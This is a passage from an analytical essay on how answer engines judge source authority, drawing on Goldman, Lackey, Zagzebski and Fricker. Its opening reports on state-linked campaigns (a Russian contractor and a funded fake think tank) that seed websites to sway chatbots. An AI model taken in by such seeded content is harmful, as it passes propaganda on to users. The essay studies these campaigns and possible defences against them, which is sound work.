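| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Two models | Contested claims on thinly covered topics | 70% and 71% |

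These figures can't establish a trend, because each study chose its own questions and its own definition of repeating a claim. If Demos had added the answers that used a claim without mentioning its origin, its figure would have been about 48%. The Global Disinformation Index counted "contested or false" claims, and some contested claims may be true. The highest rate came from the study that deliberately looked for gaps in coverage, which fits Alyukov and colleagues' explanation. A small, informal test described by UTS (2025) fits it too. After fact-checks had filled the gap, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false claims and linked to fact-checkers.

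But the evidence for gaps is also consistent with deliberate seeding. A propagandist who publishes thousands of articles a day would succeed first on subjects nobody else has covered. Often the gap exists because the story is invented. Reputable outlets have no reason to write about a secret laboratory in Armenia until someone makes one up, and until they debunk it, the propaganda is the only coverage. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void on purpose, and Lawfare describes both gaps and deliberate seeding. The results from Alyukov and colleagues are better evidence against the stronger claim that Russia has corrupted chatbots in general. Because the researchers counted links to live pages, their results reveal little about what the models learned in training.

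InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. The documents describe plans for Wikipedia-style websites meant to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. At least three such sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. The plans are direct evidence of the agency's intent, but they do not show what it achieved. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Russian disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

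Russia is not alone in this. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?*, a fake American think tank, with funding from the Israeli government, published about 100 reports with no named authors in nine days to make chatbots more favourable to Israel.

The dispute matters mainly because it affects what companies should do. If hostile websites are the main problem, an engine can block them, and the Global Disinformation Index suggests a regularly updated list of sites linked to hostile states. Such a list would stop the known Pravda sites, but it would miss their articles once an unlisted site or a Wikipedia editor had copied them. If gaps are the main problem, blocking one network still lets another fill them. Alyukov and colleagues want search engines to flag queries with few reliable results, both to users and to the models that rely on those engines.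 They also want news organisations to fill some gaps in advance, though no newsroom could keep up with 10,000 articles a day.

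## When authority is a good guide to truth

An answer engine relies on a source's standing because it usually can't check the claim itself. People have the same difficulty with doctors and lawyers. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks the same question about a world where nearly everyone depends on specialists, and much of his answer also applies to a system choosing between web pages.

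### Choosing between experts without being one

Goldman imagines a novice listening to two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. She has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to judge between them, and no time to become an expert herself. Goldman defines an expert as someone with a substantial body of true beliefs and the skill to answer new questions. He distinguishes this from a reputation for expertise, and source reliability differs from source authority in the same way.

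He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use. An answer engine can observe part of each:

| Evidence | What an engine can observe | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | The text of their pages | A short extract may leave the argument out |
| Agreement from other experts | How many pages make the same claim | Copies look like agreement |
| Credentials and other experts' ratings | Links, quality scores, the publisher's name | A vendor can buy space on a respected site |
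| Interests and biases | A disclosure, if the extract includes it | Many payments stay hidden |
| Track record | Past claims that events later confirmed or refuted | Someone has to match claims with outcomes |

Arguments are of limited help to a novice because she can't check most of the premises. She can still notice if one expert answers every objection and the other never does, which is some evidence that the first knows more. A quick, smooth manner is much weaker evidence, since coached witnesses have it too. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it. GEO has created such a market for web pages. Web pages also rarely include replies to other pages, so an engine may never see how the vendor responds to the laboratory's objections. A language model does have one advantage over Goldman's novice, because it has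 learned something about most subjects and may recognise a bad argument.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, and those funded by drug companies 5%. Companies may also have picked more promising drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole gap. An engine can use evidence about interests to choose between sources only if one side has less at stake. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero (2016) asks what to do when every available expert may have an interest in the answer, and suspects this is our usual situation. It is certainly common among product reviewers who earn a commission on each sale.

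Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Someone who doesn't understand a field can still judge many of its past answers, because they become easy to check later. Only a specialist can work out in advance whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can see whether the prediction was right. Anyone can also check whether the repair a mechanic recommends gets a car running. An engine could in principle check track records better than a juror, because it can search years of old pages for a laboratory's early warnings and compare them with outbreaks that everyone later acknowledged. Once a few experts have passed this test, their judgement of other experts becomes evidence too. TrustRank similarly spreads trust from chosen sites, but here the starting sites would have to be accurate as well as free of spam.

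The test fails where nobody ever finds out who was right. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices' judgements, or even chance. This can't be true of predicting eclipses or repairing cars, but it is a serious worry in fields with slow or ambiguous results, where credentials may certify little more than agreement with the people who issue them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* recommends giving up on the problem. That seems too pessimistic for subjects with visible outcomes, but the difficulty is a reason to distrust a single authority score that treats all of a site's subjects alike.

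### When another voice adds nothing

Of the five kinds of evidence, agreement is the easiest for a machine to count. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule why counting can mislead. Let *H* be the claim that Product A misses many viruses, *X* the event that one source asserts it, and *Y* the event that a second source does. Together they multiply the odds in favour of *H* by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

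The first fraction is the evidence from the first source alone. The second compares how likely the second source is to agree with the first when the claim is true and when it is false.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the odds start even and the laboratory reports the fault 80% of the time if it exists and 20% if it doesn't. Its report multiplies the odds by four, which makes the claim 80% likely. A website that reprints everything the laboratory publishes would reprint this report whether or not the fault exists, so the second fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. The same happens if the website reprints only 40% of the reports, as long as it chooses them without regard to their truth. But if a second laboratory repeats the test, and confirms 90% of true findings and 30% of false ones, the second fraction is 3. The odds rise to 12 to 1 and the probability to 92%.

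A second source that agrees with the first adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one. Goldman concludes that a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group that follows its leaders. He wouldn't trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Jennifer Lackey makes a related objection, which Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains through a logic exam. A cheat sees that Anna has written one answer and Beth and Chad another, but Chad copied Beth. Lackey points out that Chad may have checked Beth's working, or chosen her because she is good at logic. Either would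 give his agreement some weight. If he copied blindly, he was irrational, and she thinks this alone explains why his answer shouldn't count.

Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies or behaves irrationally. One person tells the sex of a chicken from its head movements, and millions of others tell it from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and the one person says "female", the millions add no more than a single user of their method would. Barnett therefore asks whether an observer could have predicted the agreement. A second person's agreement adds evidence if they might have caught a mistake, but not if they were certain to reach the same answer as the first.

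Barnett's test suits the web better than a search for copied text. Ten sites that ask the same chatbot to review Product A may share no sentences but still rely on the same method. Barnett also describes someone who always adopts the majority view of three friends. Her opinion may be the most reliable of the four, but it is worthless to anyone who already knows what the friends think. The same applies to a site that averages other sites' ratings, and to an AI answer that someone publishes as a new web page. Lackey's point still holds in a narrower form. If a newspaper checked the laboratory's report before reprinting it, that check is evidence.

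### How a mark of authority loses its value

Links, credentials and a confident style are all marks that reliable sources tend to have. They help only while unreliable sources have them less often. Suppose half of all sites are reliable, and that 80% of the reliable sites and 10% of the unreliable ones carry a certain mark. The probability that a marked site is reliable is

$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{mark}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.89$$

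Unreliable sites then learn to imitate the mark, and 60% of them acquire it. Replacing 0.1 with 0.6 brings the probability down to 0.57. For 1,000 sites, the figures are:

| Unreliable sites with the mark | Marked sites that are reliable | Marked sites that are unreliable | Chance that a marked site is reliable | Chance that an unmarked site is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
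| 60% | 400 | 300 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 400 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The reliable sites haven't changed. An engine that learned how much weight to give the mark under the conditions in the first row will give it too much weight under those in the second, and the marked pages themselves may show no sign of this.

Easy text generation can also change the mix of reliable and unreliable sites. If only one site in five is reliable, a marked site has a 0.67 probability of being reliable before imitation and 0.25 after it, even though most reliable sites still carry the mark.

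A mark of authority stays useful longer if it is hard to fake. Anyone can register a .org address or ask a chatbot for a more authoritative tone in a few minutes. Ten years of correct predictions are much harder to fake, though a vendor could answer easy questions honestly for years and lie only about its own product.

### Credibility unfairly withheld

In the same example, 100 of the 500 reliable sites have no mark, so an engine that admits only marked sites excludes a fifth of the reliable ones. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that some errors of this kind wrong the speaker as well as misleading the listener. She calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice about someone's identity, such as race or sex, leads a hearer to give that person too little credibility. One of her main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury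 refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a black man, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth.

Not every underrated source fits this description. The volunteer antivirus tester is obscure, but nobody is prejudiced against them. The case of the TrustRank assessor who couldn't judge sites without English translations comes closer, because people could lose standing over the language they write in, even if he had no prejudice. Fricker's account centres on the hearer's prejudice, so it takes some stretching to cover a ranking system that has no prejudice of its own but reproduces the effects of other people's.

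Such exclusions also damage the evidence. Goldman notes, drawing on feminist philosophers, that a discipline that excludes people with certain viewpoints may miss facts they would have noticed. Its members then agree partly because those people are missing, and an engine that counts their agreement as evidence will give it too much weight.

Sometimes the most authoritative institution is wrong. In March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on Twitter that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". That July, 239 scientists signed an open letter asking health authorities to recognise that the virus could spread through the air. The WHO changed its advice in stages, and by the end of 2021 its public guidance described airborne spread. Similarly, in the 1980s most specialists blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that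 a bacterium usually caused them. Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

These cases don't justify favouring outsiders in general. Many people contradicted the WHO in 2020, including those who blamed the virus on 5G phone masts, and most of their claims don't deserve attention. The dissenters who turned out to be right had relevant training and evidence that others could examine. An engine that judged sources only by the institution's name could not have distinguished the letter's signatories from the people who blamed 5G.

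### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

A novice who has found an authority still has to decide how far to defer to it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave an unusually strong answer in a 2012 book, which Baril reviews in *Epistemic Authority*. On her view, if I carefully judge that I'll do better by believing what someone else believes than by working it out myself, that person's belief "replaces my other reasons". She counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense.

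Zagzebski's main argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and concerns track records. Suppose an authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and I answer 60%, with independent mistakes. If I always follow the authority, I'll be right 90% of the time. If I stick to my own answer in a quarter of our disagreements, chosen at random, I'll be right only 82.5% of the time. She also points to experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time, while people bet on green only 75% of the time and are right about 62.5% of the time.

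Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, answers that following an authority except when it is clearly wrong is better than always following it. If the authority is right 90% of the time and I can spot one in five of its mistakes without raising any false alarms, my score rises to 92%. But to notice that an answer is absurd, I have to compare it with everything else I believe, including the reasons I was supposed to have set aside. Zagzebski replies that a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour can lose her authority over me. Lackey thinks that rejecting the doctor's authority on these grounds is still weighing evidence. She adds that Zagzebski's view gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, which happens to answer engines all the time.

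Lackey would treat experts as advisers, as a jury should, and count their word as one piece of evidence among others. But people who are bad at judging a subject may also be bad at weighing advice about it. Lackey describes someone who knows that she is poor at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If she weighs his judgement against her own, her blind spots may distort the weighing. Defenders of Zagzebski's view also object that an authority has usually considered the novice's reasons already, so adding them counts them twice. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, doubts that this objection works, because a novice who learns that an authority finds a reason convincing gains new information about that reason. He also describes a moderate position, on which novices can be right to replace their own reasons when they are clueless and the authority is known to be highly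 reliable.

The moderate position seems right for answer engines. An engine should take a bank's phone number only from the bank's own website, disregarding its other evidence, but it should weigh that evidence when judging whether Product A is any good. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, makes the useful refinement that someone who defers completely should believe what the adviser would believe if she also had that person's extra evidence. A user can try this by giving the engine information it may lack, such as the age of the computer that needs protecting.

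### The engine as an authority

Readers face Goldman's problem again when they decide whether to trust the engine. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems qualify as authorities, and that their output should add to a person's reasons without replacing them. People should withhold or reconsider their trust in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
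- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system may not have considered.

Lange's examples include systems that read medical scans, which developers can validate for one task. An answer engine takes questions on any subject, so its user can rarely tell whether the first condition applies. The third is also hard to apply if the engine has settled a disagreement between its sources without mentioning it.

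Other philosophers doubt that such systems can be authorities at all. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high accuracy amounts to expertise. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* points out that testimony usually requires an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack. With a list of links, it is at least clear that the publishers are testifying. But when an engine merges three pages into one sentence, it may produce a claim that none of the publishers made.

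Lackey's example of Matilda, a cancer specialist, shows that an expert can also be right without being able to explain why. Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a competent colleague who gave her the diagnosis without the test results. The diagnosis is correct, but she can't answer questions about it, and Lackey argues that an expert shouldn't assert something on that basis. A model that has read only a headline and 200 characters of a laboratory's report is no better placed than Matilda to answer questions about the findings, even if it replies fluently.

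Citations are supposed to let readers check an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. People reported more trust when there were citations, even if the researchers had chosen them at random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, although people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check. Few people seem to check in ordinary use. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in about 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. A citation is therefore another mark of authority that can lose its value, because it can raise trust whether or not the linked page supports the answer.

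### Picking a winner, showing the disagreement or declining

When sources conflict, an engine can choose one side, describe both or decline to answer. The stakes should affect this choice. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs *c*, and no answer is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the engine's best answer is right, answering is worthwhile on average when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

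If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, as it might for a question about a cheap antivirus program, *p* has to exceed 0.5. If the harm is 20 times the benefit, as it easily could be for a bank's phone number, the threshold is 0.95. The marked site in the earlier example, with a 0.89 chance of being reliable, would be good enough for the first question but not the second. After imitation lowers that chance to 0.57, the site would barely be good enough for the first. Declining to answer isn't always worth 0, though, because it can leave a worried customer to call the first number that turns up somewhere else.

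Showing the disagreement fits Lackey's view of experts as advisers. She argues that two conflicting experts give a person more evidence to weigh, and that someone who can't tell which is right can often tell which explains the matter better. But an answer engine rewrites both sides in the same fluent style, which removes many of the differences that person would use to compare them. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public isn't equipped to settle disagreements between experts. If so, an engine that only describes the two sides leaves the hardest part, deciding between them, to readers who are less able to do it than the engine is.

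Presenting both sides can make a settled question look open, as some chatbots did when they treated the Pravda network's made-up claims as one side of a dispute. An engine should therefore choose one side when the other consists of copies or has no evidence that others can examine. Presenting both makes more sense when independent sources with good records still disagree, as they did about airborne spread of COVID-19 in the summer of 2020.

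An engine that does show a disagreement can include the evidence on Goldman's list. For example, it could write that the laboratory found Product A missed many new viruses, that the maker says it stopped them all, and that four review sites repeat the maker's statement without having tested the product. Readers can then see who has an interest, who tested the product and how many independent sources there are. To write this, the engine must first work out that the four reviews were copies.
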